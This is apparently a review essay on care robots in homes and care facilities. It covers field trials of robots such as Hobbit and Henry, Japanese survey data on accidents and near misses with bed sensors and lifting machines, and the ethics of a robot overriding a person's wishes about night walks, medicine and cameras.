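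Keeping some battery power in reserve would take away little useful time by comparison. Vincze and colleagues say that Hobbit must always have at least 30 percent of its charge left so that it can find the user and get through an emergency call. If the battery drained evenly, this reserve would take up about two and a half of the robot's eight hours of battery life, but users tired of the robot after about two hours. But Hobbit didn't always keep this reserve. Bajones reports only one case in which the log recorded the battery level when the robot went to recharge by itself, and the level was 9 percent.

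Speed required a harder compromise. Henry slowed down or steered round people in the corridor, and Hobbit's users complained that it was slow to respond. When one of the STRANDS robots got stuck on a carpet, its software commanded a higher speed to pull it free, which worked in only 16 of 263 attempts. This tactic is also questionable near someone with poor balance, since the robot could lurch forward when it comes free.

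Hobbit's stop command had some fault on 60 of the 268 days, although stopping should be the robot's most dependable function. The robot also had an on/off switch, but the user had to walk up to the robot to use it. Vincze and colleagues suggest a separate cancel button that also works from a distance. This would make the robot only slightly less useful, if at all, and seems an obvious addition.

### Four practices from the 2026 review

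Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend four practices to make robots more reliable and acceptable in care homes and private homes: scheduling the robot's sessions, giving carers quick controls, providing another way to communicate when speech fails, and logging faults. The evidence comes mainly from robots that talk, keep people company or carry video calls, including Pepper, Paro, the tabletop companion ElliQ and the wheeled screen temi. None of these robots did physical work.

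Early reports on temi in long-term care support scheduling, since residents were interested in visits and activities if staff had planned the sessions and chosen the content. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which Paro did better in structured sessions. Hobbit's users used it every day for three weeks without a timetable, although many felt obliged to because they were in a trial. Henry's software took an approach between these two, learning when and where people used the robot's screen and planning its day accordingly. Hanheide, Hebesberger and Krajník studied this over a long deployment in *The When, Where, and How*. The number of successful interactions per day rose during the 2015 trial, but there was no comparison group, so people may simply have been getting used to the robot.

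The evidence for quick staff controls comes largely from a three-month study of Pepper in a care home. Staff used the robot for about an hour a day, and this worked better when they could easily adapt the activities. In follow-up work at several facilities, a simple mobile app for changing the content made staff less dependent on technicians. The review attributes these results to a 2025 paper, but the usage figure seems to come from *Care Workers Making Use of Robots* (Wieching, Fitzpatrick and Wulf), which recorded 1 hour and 7 minutes of use a day and also found that the robot did little to reduce workload. Some developers have since built staff control into the product. *Lessons Learnt from Deploying ARI in Residential Care* (Cooper and Ferro, 2022) describes sheltered apartments with the social robot ARI, where carers enter the menu and the events that residents can sign up for.

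The review's advice on speech relies on tests in which speech recognition did worse with older voices in noisy homes. Hobbit provides stronger evidence from the field. Its speech recognition failed most of the time for most users, who turned to the touchscreen and call buttons. But combining touch and gesture controls created a new problem, because Hobbit sometimes mistook reaching for the screen for the "come closer" gesture, which tells it to drive towards the person. Bajones's remedy is for the robot to wait a fraction of a second before acting on a gesture made close by, in case a touch follows.

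Logging has the clearest engineering benefit. The review recommends recording how often the robot docks successfully, wrongly detects that someone has spoken to it, and raises an alert. The STRANDS robots recorded how long each stretch of a route took and whether they got through, then planned later trips to avoid the places where they had got stuck. Hobbit's logs showed that it could wait indefinitely for an internal reply that had been lost. An ordinary household will not read such logs, so a supplier would have to, and would then receive a detailed record of life in the home.

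All four practices are sensible and take little effort. But nobody seems to have compared similar homes with and without them, so it is hard to say how much each one helps.

### Does more independence mean less supervision?

Henry's two years in Vienna suggest that a robot can become more independent without breaking down more often. Henry's average run grew almost fivefold, and the robot spent a larger share of its permitted hours working. Better engineering seems to have produced both improvements, though Henry's tasks also changed.

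Much of the supervision was still needed, however, and passers-by took over part of it from the engineers. Pushing the robot every few hours is a small burden in a corridor full of staff, but in a private home the only person available may use a walking frame, and the robot may weigh as much as they do. A lighter robot, or one that can safely free itself after a bumper stop, would need less of this help. Until such a robot exists, two weeks of running without an expert is a poor guide to how a robot would manage with one frail person.

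Hobbit also created work when it acted on its own. Someone had to deal with each false alarm. The robot sometimes drove off to its charging station while the user was still playing a game on its screen. When it left the station by itself, users didn't always know why, and some cancelled a patrol or reminder meant to help them. Bajones concludes that a robot should say what it is about to do and why. This seems right, though announcing every action could become another interruption, and people with hearing loss or dementia may not follow the announcements.

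Physical tasks are likely to need more supervision than driving because more can go wrong. To pick up a pair of glasses, Hobbit had to understand where the user was pointing, drive to a suitable spot, see the object, work out a grip, close the gripper and place the glasses on the tray. If each of the six steps worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed only 53 percent of the time. Newer software may make robots much better at seeing and gripping than they were in 2015, and a robot that notices a failed step can try again. But a general household assistant would attempt longer tasks, which would offset some of that gain.

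The trials provide very little evidence about how safe a robot's arm is near a frail person. Henry had no arm, and only 49 of Hobbit's pick-up attempts ran to completion. Even if nobody was hurt in Hobbit's 268 days of use, that period would be too short to rule out a serious risk. When an event doesn't occur in a given number of days, the 95 percent upper limit on its daily rate is roughly three divided by that number. For Hobbit, the limit would be one injury every 90 days, or about four a year in each home. A robot that could pick things up reliably would use its arm far more often, so it could injure more people than Hobbit even if each movement were safer.

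## How do care robots injure people, or nearly do so?

Most recorded incidents with care robots involve monitoring devices. A resident can fall if a bed sensor's alert is missing or late, or if staff ignore it. Lifting machines and powered baths can injure people directly, for example by trapping a leg. They appear less often in the records, partly because fewer homes own them.

The best source is the Mitsubishi Research Institute's MHLW-funded survey, *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業* (2021). In late 2020 the institute wrote to 1,517 facilities that had introduced care robots, and 639 replied. Over the previous year, 29 of them (4.5 percent) had had an accident with a care robot that needed medical attention, and 89 (13.9 percent) had had a near miss. The questionnaire defined near misses broadly, including missed alarms, false alarms and falls that didn't need a doctor. Among facilities that gave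 a number, the mean was about three accidents (median one) or five near misses (median two), so a few facilities had a large share of the incidents.

These figures are old, and they depend on what managers remembered or had on file. The institute collected few cases involving devices other than monitoring devices. It also had little data from private homes, so for private homes it relied on what facilities and manufacturers expected to go wrong. The figures come from Japan, and the mix of incidents in European homes could differ.

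The institute also interviewed six facilities, chosen from those that discussed robot safety at least once a month. They were probably more careful than most, but their accounts show how things go wrong much better than the percentages do. The institute's companion guide, *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), describes 27 cases, some from the same interviews. The institute adapted the cases for teaching, so they can't show how often each kind of incident happens.

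### Alerts that never arrive

The simplest silent failure is a bed sensor that is switched off. One interviewed facility said staff could easily forget to switch a sensor on, or to restart it after pressing pause. The device had no automatic timer, and the facility knew of no remedy except trying to remember. In the guide, a carer switches off a sensor because the resident is sitting calmly, then leaves to help someone else. Staff later find the resident lying beside the bed.

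Sometimes a sensor works but its alert doesn't reach staff. A carer at one of the facilities missed a notification after accidentally pressing the volume button while running with the phone in a pocket. Staff there now carry their phones in waist pouches. A carer described in the guide couldn't reach a ringing phone because the straps of a wearable lifting aid held the pocket shut. In another case, a resident wore a sensor that predicts when someone needs the toilet, but nobody had paired it with its relay, so staff received no notification.

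Floor sensors also have to be in the right place. テクノエイド協会, Japan's Association for Technical Aids, keeps an online casebook of 434 incidents with care equipment of all kinds. In one, someone had moved a sensor mat and not put it back, and a resident who needed help with transfers got up without setting it off. In another, the mat was working, but it created a new danger because a resident who wanted to go to the toilet without staff noticing nearly fell while trying to get out of bed without touching it.

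Some sensors show "out of bed" whenever they can't detect a heartbeat or breathing. In one case in the casebook, staff saw this message, could see from the doorway that the resident was in bed, and assumed the sensor was wrong. The association warns that a person in this situation may have died, and that staff should go to the bedside.

These simple causes have persisted. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the association collected 456 reports of accidents and near misses through prefectures and other channels. Forty involved systems that detect wandering or leaving the bed. Eight of these resembled the misplaced mat case, and six resembled a case in which staff forgot to switch the device on.

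### From movement to arrival

An alert may come too late even when it works. The table breaks down one bed-exit alarm at night, when the carer is busy with another resident. The times are all assumed, but the problems in the last column come from the institute's interviews and the guide.

| Step | Assumed time | Problem in a reported case |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor registers that the resident is sitting up | 5 seconds | A setting delayed the alert by about five minutes |
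| The alert reaches the carer's phone | 2 seconds | Nobody had paired the sensor with its relay |
| The carer notices the alert | 8 seconds | The phone's volume was down |
| The carer decides whether to go | 5 seconds | The camera image lagged, so a resident who was already walking, or had fallen, still seemed to be in bed |
| The carer makes the other resident safe | 30 seconds | The carer left the other resident in a lifting machine |
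| The carer gets to the room | 20 seconds | The room was badly placed for a quick response |

The total delay is 70 seconds. If the resident stands up 40 seconds after starting to move, the carer arrives 30 seconds late. A carer with nobody else to look after would arrive in 40 seconds, just in time. Even an instant sensor and a perfect network would save only seven seconds, so most of the delay comes from staffing and the layout of the building.

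The alert delay of about five minutes is an exception. It occurred with a setting that one interviewed facility used to notify staff when a resident left the bed, and the resident was already standing when staff arrived. With the other times unchanged, that delay would increase the 70 seconds to about six minutes. The facility's committee now checks that the setting suits the resident.

A home could instead set its sensors to react as soon as a resident stirs, but this would produce more false alarms. If a carer covers 20 residents and each stirs six times a night, the carer's phone would ring 120 times. One of the facilities had planned to put a sensor in every bed, but decided to use them only for residents who needed one because the other sensors would add unnecessary alarms.

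Staff can also learn to ignore real alarms when false ones are frequent. In a recent case from the association's casebook, the alarm in a room with a visitor kept going off, and staff left it because they thought it was false. Their receiver couldn't handle several alerts at once, so they were late to learn that a resident in another room had left the bed.

A late alert can still be useful, because without a sensor, a resident who falls just after a round may lie on the floor until the next one. The survey could count such a fall as a care-robot incident even if the sensor brought help sooner. This defence of the sensors is weaker in homes that have given up scheduled rounds.

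### New staff, new beds and interruptions

The only fracture described in the interviews happened about two weeks after a facility installed a monitoring device. Staff weren't yet used to its buttons, and it wasn't operating as it should have been. They noticed too late, and the resident fell. The facility also concluded that the room was a poor choice because staff took too long to reach it after an alert. On another occasion, a carer who had answered an alert pressed the right-hand button instead of the left and stopped the device.

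If a hurried carer can stop a monitor by pressing the wrong one of two buttons, the design is partly at fault, although more practice before the device went into use would probably have helped. In *福祉用具の安全な利用を推進するための調査研究事業* (2012), the association attributed about 60 percent of serious product accidents to misuse, carelessness or a poor match between the user, the equipment and the setting. But a confusing control can cause misuse, and a poor match may be the fault of whoever chose the equipment.

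A machine can also become unsuitable when the room or the resident changes, or be unsuitable for a resident even though it works for others. One facility replaced a bed with a low one, and its transfer aid no longer fitted underneath, but staff tried to force it into use anyway. Nobody was hurt, and the facility recognised the danger but didn't count this as a near miss. In the guide, staff kept using a bed sensor with a resident who was becoming unsettled, and the resident broke its cable. The association describes a standing lift that nearly injured the knee of a resident who couldn't straighten it. The carer had used the lift because it had worked for other people.

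Repeating the suitability check would probably have prevented all three problems. But facilities may not think to do this when they get a new bed, because the resident and the lifting machine haven't changed, and the person who orders the bed may never use the lift.

Interruptions are harder to prevent. In one of the guide's cases, a carer had just put a resident into a lifting machine when another resident's call bell rang. The carer left to answer it and returned to find the first resident distressed. The guide mentions no injury, but a frightened person might try to climb out. In another case, a carer put on a wearable aid while talking to colleagues at a shift handover and forgot to check the belt. It was loose, and the carer and the resident nearly lost their balance during the next transfer.

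If a call bell rings while a carer is using a lifting machine alone, and nobody else is free, the carer has to choose between leaving one resident in the lift and making another wait. The resident who rang may already be getting out of bed.

### Trapped limbs and worn parts

The direct injuries in the records usually have simple mechanical causes. In one case from the association's casebook, carers were washing two residents on stretchers, one on each side of a bath that moves up and down. When one carer raised the bath, it trapped the other resident's leg. In the guide, a resident's arm hung down on the side away from the carer as the seat went into the bath, and the hand nearly got caught between the seat and the bath. Both times, a carer couldn't see the body part that the machine was about to press on.

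Similar incidents happen with transfer aids. While a carer was pushing one machine, a tall resident's foot stuck out from it and hit a door frame. Another machine hit a barefoot carer's toes. With one standing lift, the carer hadn't pushed the pads far enough under the resident's armpits. The pads came out during the lift, and the resident tipped backwards.

Small bumps may go unrecorded. One interviewed facility said that it sometimes bumped its transfer aid into the toilet door or a wheelchair, but that it didn't consider such light bumps near misses. That may be reasonable when the bump only scratches a door, but the same bump could tear an old person's skin. If staff don't record the harmless bumps, nobody can tell how often the machine comes close to hitting someone's leg.

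Wear is easier to deal with, if someone checks for it. Staff at one facility noticed that a screw had come out of a transfer aid. Nobody was hurt, and the staff now tighten the screws twice a week when they charge the machine.

Two people in the casebook were stranded when their lifts failed. One was using a lift alone when its old battery failed, and was left hanging in the air. The manuals for most such lifts say that a helper must operate them, but this person's home-care hours were limited. The other couldn't get out of a bath because the cable of the lift's remote control broke. The remote had already failed to respond several times, but staff hadn't considered this serious.

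Both lifts stopped without dropping anyone, which is usually the less dangerous way for a lift to fail. But in February 2021, the back section of a powered bed in Aichi Prefecture suddenly dropped, seriously injuring a person in their eighties, according to MHLW's list of serious product accidents. The cause was still under investigation when the ministry published the entry.

A machine can also endanger its user while working as designed. A powered walker in the casebook braked when its user turned onto a steep downhill path, and the user almost fell. It was supposed to slow down on slopes, but the user wasn't expecting it. An ordinary walker has its own dangers on a slope, but it doesn't brake by itself. Another powered walker stopped on gravel, where such walkers often aren't meant to be used.

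### Why few reported injuries don't prove safety

We can't tell whether 4.5 percent is a low share of facilities to have had an accident, because the institute didn't count how many nights the sensors ran or how many transfers the machines made. A facility that owns a lifting machine but never uses it will report no accidents with it. The institute also had no comparison group of similar facilities without robots.

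Facilities that pay more attention to safety seem to report more incidents. In the survey, 195 facilities had a committee that dealt with the safe use of robots and related equipment. About 24 percent of them reported a near miss, compared with 9.5 percent of the others, and 6.7 percent reported an accident, compared with 3.6 percent of the others.

The committees probably didn't make the robots more dangerous. Some facilities may have set up a committee after an accident, but only 13 of the 195 gave frequent incidents as a reason. Facilities with committees may also own more robots, which would explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because these facilities notice and record more incidents. If so, a facility may report no incidents because it isn't looking for them.

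The mix of reports also suggests that near misses are underreported. The institute cites Heinrich's law, an old rule of thumb from factory safety that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor accidents for every serious accident, or ten near misses per accident. The facilities that gave numbers reported about 370 near misses and 72 accidents, or about five near misses per accident. Heinrich's ratio may not apply to care homes, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

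Of the 456 incidents in the newer reports that the association collected, 286 hurt or killed someone, 102 were recorded as harmless, and 68 had an unknown outcome. Most involved wheelchairs, beds and other ordinary equipment. People are probably much more likely to send in a report when someone has been hurt, which would make injuries look more common relative to near misses than they really are.

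Municipal statistics can fail to show a device's role even in a serious accident. The city of Kitakyushu received 2,022 accident reports from residential care services in fiscal 2025, 1,108 of them about falls. The city sorts accidents by what happened to the person and has no column for equipment, so a fall beside a switched-off bed sensor is recorded like any other fall. In Kawaguchi, a city near Tokyo, the type of accident was unknown in 173 of 1,056 reports, up from 95 of 931 the year before. Staff who don't know how a person got hurt are unlikely to know whether a machine played a part.

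Facilities may also wrongly attribute accidents to care robots. A resident may fall because of a sudden drop in blood pressure while a sensor is working perfectly, and the facility may still report an accident with a care robot. Better records could therefore lower the count for some devices. But missed cases probably outnumber wrongly attributed ones, because staff have to notice a sensor's failure before they can report it.

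### Who learns about an incident

Of the 639 facilities in the survey, 84.0 percent had no manual for accidents involving a robot, and 40.7 percent had not assessed the risks before introducing their devices. Nearly three-quarters had a clear way to report incidents internally, almost always the same one they used for other accidents. Sharing one process saves effort, but the reports can omit the device. One interviewed facility names the device in its official accident reports so that the authorities learn how people are using it.

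Few facilities share information about near misses with manufacturers. In the survey, 7.7 percent reported near misses to manufacturers, and 7.0 percent received information about near misses from them. The institute also surveyed manufacturers. Of the 23 that replied, ten had heard about accidents or near misses from facilities, and six supplied facilities with such information. A manufacturer that never hears about a confusing pair of buttons has no reason to change them, and the same mistake may happen at another facility.

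Better forms alone may not fix this. For the project *福祉機器開発における評価のための情報共有モデルの開発*, Homma (2026) of Waseda University asked experts in care and machine safety about checklists for sharing safety information during the development of assistive devices. Homma found that the checklists were easy to fill in, but the experts thought that they left out too much and that sharing the information would not improve safety enough.

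The association's national collection relies on voluntary reports. Its latest request to prefectures, from July 2026, in principle excludes incidents caused by the product itself, although it accepts those with unknown causes and those that clearly result from ageing or poor maintenance. The exclusion makes sense because other bodies investigate defective products, but it means the collection can't show how often design is to blame, and a reader could easily conclude that nearly all accidents are the fault of staff or residents. MHLW's *福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025) combines cases from both sources, but it analyses and adapts them, so it can't be used for counting either.

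The association's *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報* also counts the incidents that public bodies published between April 2023 and March 2025. NITE, one of these bodies, tests products and investigates accidents with them. The published incidents are very different from those reported through prefectures.

| | Reports through prefectures | Incidents published by public bodies |
|---|---|---|
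| Total | 456 | 75 |
| In care facilities | 389 | 8 |
| In private homes, excluding transport | 37 | 53 |
| Deaths | 1 | 33 |
| Serious injuries | 116 | 38 |
| Minor injuries | 169 | 3 |
| No injury | 102 | 0 |

Mobility scooters and powered beds account for more than half of the published incidents, and neither robots nor sensors have their own category. This is only weak evidence that robots are safer, because few private homes have robots, and when a sensor gives no warning, the family may see only a fall and not suspect the product.

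The difference between the columns matters more for household robots. Facilities report many incidents that hurt someone slightly or not at all, while incidents in private homes mostly become public when someone has died or been badly injured. Smaller incidents at home seem to be recorded very rarely. In Kitakyushu, businesses that rent out care equipment reported one accident in fiscal 2025.

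## When may a robot put a person's safety above their wishes?

When a person chooses to do something risky, a robot should usually warn them or call a carer, and should physically stop them only in rare emergencies. Robots can detect some dangers, but they can't judge whether the person understands the danger and accepts it. But calling a carer can restrict a person as much as a locked door if the carer always sends them back to bed.

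### Protection, risk and support

The case for intervening starts from carers' duty to protect people who are easily hurt and may not recognise a danger.

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, argue that limiting someone's autonomy for a short time can protect it in the long run. They draw on 21 focus groups with 123 older people, relatives and professional carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. In one scenario, 75-year-old Louis often falls but usually gets up by himself, and he doesn't let his robot alert his family. After one fall he can't get up for some time, develops a bladder infection and needs extra care from his daughters-in-law. An alert would have taken away some of his privacy but might have prevented that dependence. Some participants in every type of group thought the family's interests counted too, because the family did the extra work.

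This is a good argument for an alert, but it could justify far too many restrictions, because almost any restriction might preserve some future freedom. A person of 90 may also reasonably care more about this year than about later ones. The argument is strongest when the harm is serious and likely and a small restriction would prevent it.

The opposing view is often called the dignity of risk, a phrase that the American advocate Robert Perske popularised in a 1972 essay about people with intellectual disabilities. On this view, a life without risk leaves little room for choice, and adults don't lose the right to make unwise decisions when they become frail. A short-staffed home could use this view as an excuse for neglect, for example by claiming that a resident chose the risk of walking alone when in fact nobody would walk with them.

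Supported decision-making helps people who struggle to decide alone. A supporter explains the options in short sentences, picks a time of day when the person is alert, and helps them express a preference instead of choosing for them. With this help, they may have capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In English law, people have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself mean that someone lacks capacity, and they may be able to decide about a camera but not about stopping a heart drug. If they lack capacity, others must decide in their best interests and still consider what they want.

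A robot could repeat an explanation or store someone's earlier answers. But judging whether a person has weighed a risk is hard even for doctors, and none of the care robots in the field trials was built to do it.

### Three cases

The table shows what could happen in three situations, depending on how the robot responds.

| Response | A resident at risk of falling wants to walk alone at night | A person refuses medicine | A person with dementia objects to a camera |
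|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | The resident walks and may fall with nobody near | The person misses a dose, which may matter little or a great deal | Filming stops, and so does any fall detection that relies on it |
| Refuses | The resident stays in bed unwillingly, or struggles and falls | Reminders turn into pressure | The camera films someone who has said no |
| Warns | The resident may wait for help, or forget the warning | The person may reconsider, or explain the refusal | The person may accept the camera, then forget why it is there |
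| Calls someone | A carer can walk with the resident, or send them back to bed | A nurse can check the drug and the reason | A carer can find out what the person dislikes |

### A walk at night

Suppose a resident with weak legs wakes at two in the morning and wants to walk down the corridor alone. A bed sensor can detect that the resident is sitting up, and a robot with access to care records could also factor in a fall last month. Neither can determine whether the resident understands the risk, and both may fail to detect that a new sleeping pill has made the resident unsteady.

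If the resident has capacity, the decision is theirs. If the resident lacks capacity, staff should work out a plan with the resident and people who know them well, and choose the least restrictive option that will work. Staff should do this in the daytime, before the situation arises, so that the robot only has to follow it.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in their 2012 paper *Granny and the robots*, imagine a robot gently restraining an older person from climbing onto a chair, and warn of "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". They argue that a robot keeping someone indoors could amount to imprisonment without trial. They accept that it is hard to object to a robot stopping someone from walking into heavy traffic, but question whether its sensors could identify danger reliably.

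A rough calculation supports their doubt. Suppose a resident gets up to walk 1,000 times, and ten of those walks would end in a fall. Suppose also that a robot correctly flags nine of those ten but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. If it held the resident back every time it flagged a walk, about five in six of the walks it stopped would have been safe.

The harm these errors do depends on the robot's action. Turning on a light unnecessarily 50 times does little harm, but blocking a doorway that often is much worse, and a resident who tries to push past could fall. A robot can therefore turn on a light when it has only weak evidence of danger, but it should be nearly certain of serious harm before it holds anyone back.

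The Sharkeys describe a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues developed for a man with dementia. It used only mild measures. When he left his bed at night, the light in the toilet came on and a voice prompted him to go there. If he went near the front door, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted care staff in the building. His continence and sleep improved. But the developers had studied his habits and consulted his daughter and carers at length, so the same system might not suit someone else. The recording could also have misled him into thinking his daughter was there.

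### More sleep, or more surveillance?

Bed sensors have changed night care in many Japanese care homes. In MHLW's 2025 survey, which allowed several answers, 40.4 percent of the 2,705 services using monitoring devices said they had replaced scheduled night rounds with visits based on the resident's state. Another answer, given by 35.8 percent, was that they made rounds less often, and 20.8 percent had limited them to certain residents or areas. A quarter had changed nothing, and 3.3 percent had cut night staff. Many of the replacements must have been partial, since only a fifth of the services had stopped making scheduled rounds to residents who needed night visits.

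Fewer rounds should mean fewer opened doors and more sleep, but the evidence is modest. Among 3,162 services that claimed a productivity supplement, 19.0 percent said residents slept better, and 47.7 percent said it had become easier to know how residents were doing at night. These are the services' impressions, and the supplement also requires changes other than sensors. Homes whose sensors record sleep could easily test the effect by comparing the same residents' records before and after a change in rounds.

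Bed sensors may give restless residents less peace. One facility with sensors in every bed told the ministry that some residents set off alerts so often that staff had to keep going to their rooms. The facility then bought some cameras so that staff could check the room when an alert came. The cameras may let residents sleep, but they also let staff watch them in bed.

So the sensors have probably brought some residents both more sleep and more surveillance. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the resident. Someone who hates being woken may welcome a sensor under the mattress, while another person may prefer visits from a carer to a camera in the room.

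Lee and colleagues reported a decline in the use of physical restraint, but better management could also explain it, and there is little other evidence. The ministry's published results include no figures on restraint. Sensors plausibly help, since staff who know when a resident gets up have less reason to use belts or high bed rails.

But a count of belts and rails would miss residents who are restrained because of alerts. If a carer puts a resident back to bed after every alert, the resident doesn't get to walk, even without being tied down. The resident who nearly fell while avoiding a sensor mat may have wanted to avoid being put back to bed. Homes could measure this by recording what carers do after an alert, especially how often they help the resident go where they wanted to go.

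### A refused tablet

In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) asked 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff in Korea about a fictional man, Mr K, whose lunchtime medicine makes him very sleepy. Today he doesn't want it, but a robot keeps hovering around him and telling him to take it.

Neither group thought the robot should stop at the first refusal. Many participants wanted it to offer the medicine at least three times, then record the refusal and tell medical staff or a guardian. The researchers designed their teddy-bear robot, Dori, to stop after three prompts and send a record to the family and medical staff.

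A limit of three prompts is much better than a robot that hovers all afternoon, but using the same limit for every drug makes little sense, because missing insulin can quickly become dangerous while missing a vitamin tablet hardly matters. A survey announced on Robohub, a robotics website, took a more helpful approach by asking how the health consequences affect what a robot may do when a woman called Annie refuses her medicine.

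The robot also has limited information. A dispenser may detect that a tablet has left the tray, but not whether anyone has swallowed it. Mr K's refusal may be medically sensible, because drowsiness can cause falls and a doctor might be able to change the drug or the time of the dose. The robot should therefore report his reason as well as his refusal.

If Mr K has capacity, he may refuse the medicine even if others think this unwise. If he lacks it, a doctor or nurse has to decide whether the drug is important enough to keep trying to give it to him. The robot shouldn't make that decision or hide the tablet in his food.

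It is less clear who should hear about a refusal. In another of Jenkins and Draper's scenarios, Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers. She likes her robot's reminders to take antibiotics but not its reminders to raise her leg, and she isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves. Some older participants thought the robot should tell the nurse, since otherwise it served no purpose. A professional carer suggested that Marie and the nurse look at the robot's record together. This seems better than the robot reporting to the nurse without Marie's knowledge, because Marie can explain herself and the nurse still gets the facts.

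Jenkins and Draper suggest letting people decide in advance what happens to their information, and revisiting the decision from time to time. Dori reports to the family automatically, without this step. Kim and colleagues assumed that older people and their families have the same goals, and did not interview any older people for the design.

The German Ethics Council cites a representative survey in which three-quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink. But people who approve of a reminder may still object to a third one, or to the robot messaging their children.

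### A camera the family agreed to

Suppose a robot uses a camera to detect falls in the home of a man with dementia. His daughter agreed to the camera, but now he tells the robot to turn it off. The robot may recognise his words, or detect that he has covered the lens, but it can't determine whether he will still object tomorrow or whether he understands what the camera is for.

The daughter's agreement may carry less weight than she thinks. In England, being his daughter doesn't by itself allow her to consent for him. She would need legal authority, such as a power of attorney that covers the decision, and she would still have to act in his best interests and consider his objection. The Sharkeys ask whether children should be able to sign away a parent's privacy at all. They also point out that someone with Alzheimer's disease would probably forget that the robot was monitoring them, and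 might behave as if they were alone. If the man forgot, even his own consent would offer him little protection.

Families also tend to have different priorities. The review *Ethical framework of assistive devices* cites a study in which relatives and carers of older people were more concerned about safety than about privacy and independence. Relatives can also have interests of their own. Some professional carers in Jenkins and Draper's groups suspected that Louis's family wanted to stop him gambling online to protect their inheritance. Others in the study thought his sons had more right to intervene than his daughters-in-law, even though the women helped to care for him. So even when a family says it has agreed, people may disagree about which relatives should have been asked.

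Eindhoven University of Technology's *The dilemmas of a care robot in the home* sets out both sides of the privacy question. The argument for monitoring is that it is better to be filmed naked in the bath than to fall and lie unconscious without anyone noticing. Many people would agree if those were the only options, but a floor sensor or a carer outside the door may also work. An emergency cord may work too, if the person is still conscious.

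Participants in Kim and colleagues' study disagreed about a similar case. The fictional Mr A has nearly fallen twice and lets a robot monitor him in the bathroom, but not while he undresses. The researchers asked whether the robot should stop filming immediately if he told it to. Medical staff mostly agreed that it should, averaging 5.28. Care workers averaged 3.82. The researchers read this as opposition to stopping, but they called a score of 3.96 neutral elsewhere, so the care workers may just have been divided or unsure.

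The researchers gave priority to the care workers' views. Their solution was for Dori to calculate the positions of a person's joints from the camera images and use only those positions. This could prevent embarrassing pictures from reaching other people, but it doesn't address Mr A's objection. The camera would still point at him while he undressed, and the movements of his joints could show what he was doing.

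For the man with dementia, the robot should normally stop filming and tell a carer that the camera is off, so that nobody relies on fall detection that isn't working. The carer can then find out what bothers him and try a different sensor, or use the camera only at certain hours. Repeated objections on other days should count heavily, even if he can't explain them. Keeping the camera on briefly may be justified if he has just fallen and nobody can reach him yet.

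### What staff, residents and relatives disagreed about

The Swiss study *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* shows how people at one nursing home can disagree about the same robot. Its 23 participants were five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They discussed a therapy robot that would also walk with residents to their sessions. In interviews, they chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks. The researchers also held two group discussions and showed residents a real robot.

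Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy came up less, but it was mainly relevant when a resident refused therapy, while safety was relevant throughout the journey. The fewer mentions therefore don't mean that participants thought autonomy mattered less.

All the groups accepted a refusal of therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. Therapists already try at least twice, and staff hoped the robot could learn what works for each person. One carer warned against misusing health information to persuade residents. A robot that knows what worries a resident could pressure them very effectively.

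The sharpest disagreement was about whether residents should walk back from therapy alone. Some residents wanted to, while the carer who put safety first was thinking of those who can't judge the danger. As a compromise, the researchers suggest that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. This is sensible if staff use the message to watch the corridor, but it achieves little if they always fetch the resident. It is also hard to reconcile with the study's recommendation that a robot ask permission before telling carers that a resident feels unwell.

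*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* is a much larger study but is further from daily care. Its 298 participants worked in or had links to health care in the United States, Mexico or Chile. They watched short videos of robots that delivered supplies, lifted a patient into bed, measured vital signs or helped someone walk, then rated them on seven-point scales and answered open questions.

All four robots got good ethical ratings. The walking aid did best, with 6.16 in the United States and 6.45 in Mexico and Chile, compared with 5.85 and 6.07 for the vital-signs monitor. Participants often praised the walking aid for making patients more independent. The monitor's lower ratings are weak evidence that participants disliked surveillance, because the differences between the robots were small and many criticisms of the monitor were about carers losing clinical skills and patients losing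 human contact.

American participants more often raised safety, accountability and biased data, while Mexican and Chilean participants talked more about cost and unequal access. One participant would accept a relative's consent when a patient had dementia, while others worried about how to get valid consent from people with mental illness.

Neither study observed a robot overriding anyone. People may feel differently about a robot that accepts a resident's refusal after they find that resident on the floor. They may also feel differently about a robot that insists after experiencing that insistence themselves.

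### When more robot autonomy gives a person more choice

The Sharkeys retell a woman's account of visiting her husband in hospital. He was almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. She told a nurse, who said that staff would have changed the sheets. The Sharkeys suggest that a robotic wheelchair could help in such situations if a person could summon it and tell it to take them to the toilet.

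A wheelchair like this needs considerable autonomy to find the person and then the toilet. It would also increase the person's own autonomy, since they would no longer have to wait for a busy nurse. But with a few different settings, the same wheelchair could keep its user on the ward or take them back to bed at nine o'clock. Its effect on the user's freedom depends largely on whose instructions it follows and whether the user can overrule it.

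When a resident gets up to walk at night, a bed sensor can only call a carer, who may be busy. A robot that could walk beside the resident and steady them would let them walk without waiting. A therapist in the Swiss study wanted residents to be able to lean on the robot, because they often stop and say they feel dizzy. However, a robot strong enough to support a resident could also restrain them.

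Robots can also narrow people's choices slowly, without refusing any request. If a robot fetches every glass of water, its user may walk less and eventually lose the strength to fetch one. Sometimes the robot would help more by offering to walk with the user to get the water.

The smart home that the Sharkeys describe handled this conflict well. If the man left the cooker or a tap on for some time, the system turned it off, but he could override it. This protected him when he forgot and still let him cook when he wanted to. Such an override isn't safe for everyone, though. If a person keeps turning the gas back on and forgetting it, their carers may have to limit the override. They should review the limit whenever the person's condition changes, including when it improves.

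## What do safety standards and laws require of these robots?

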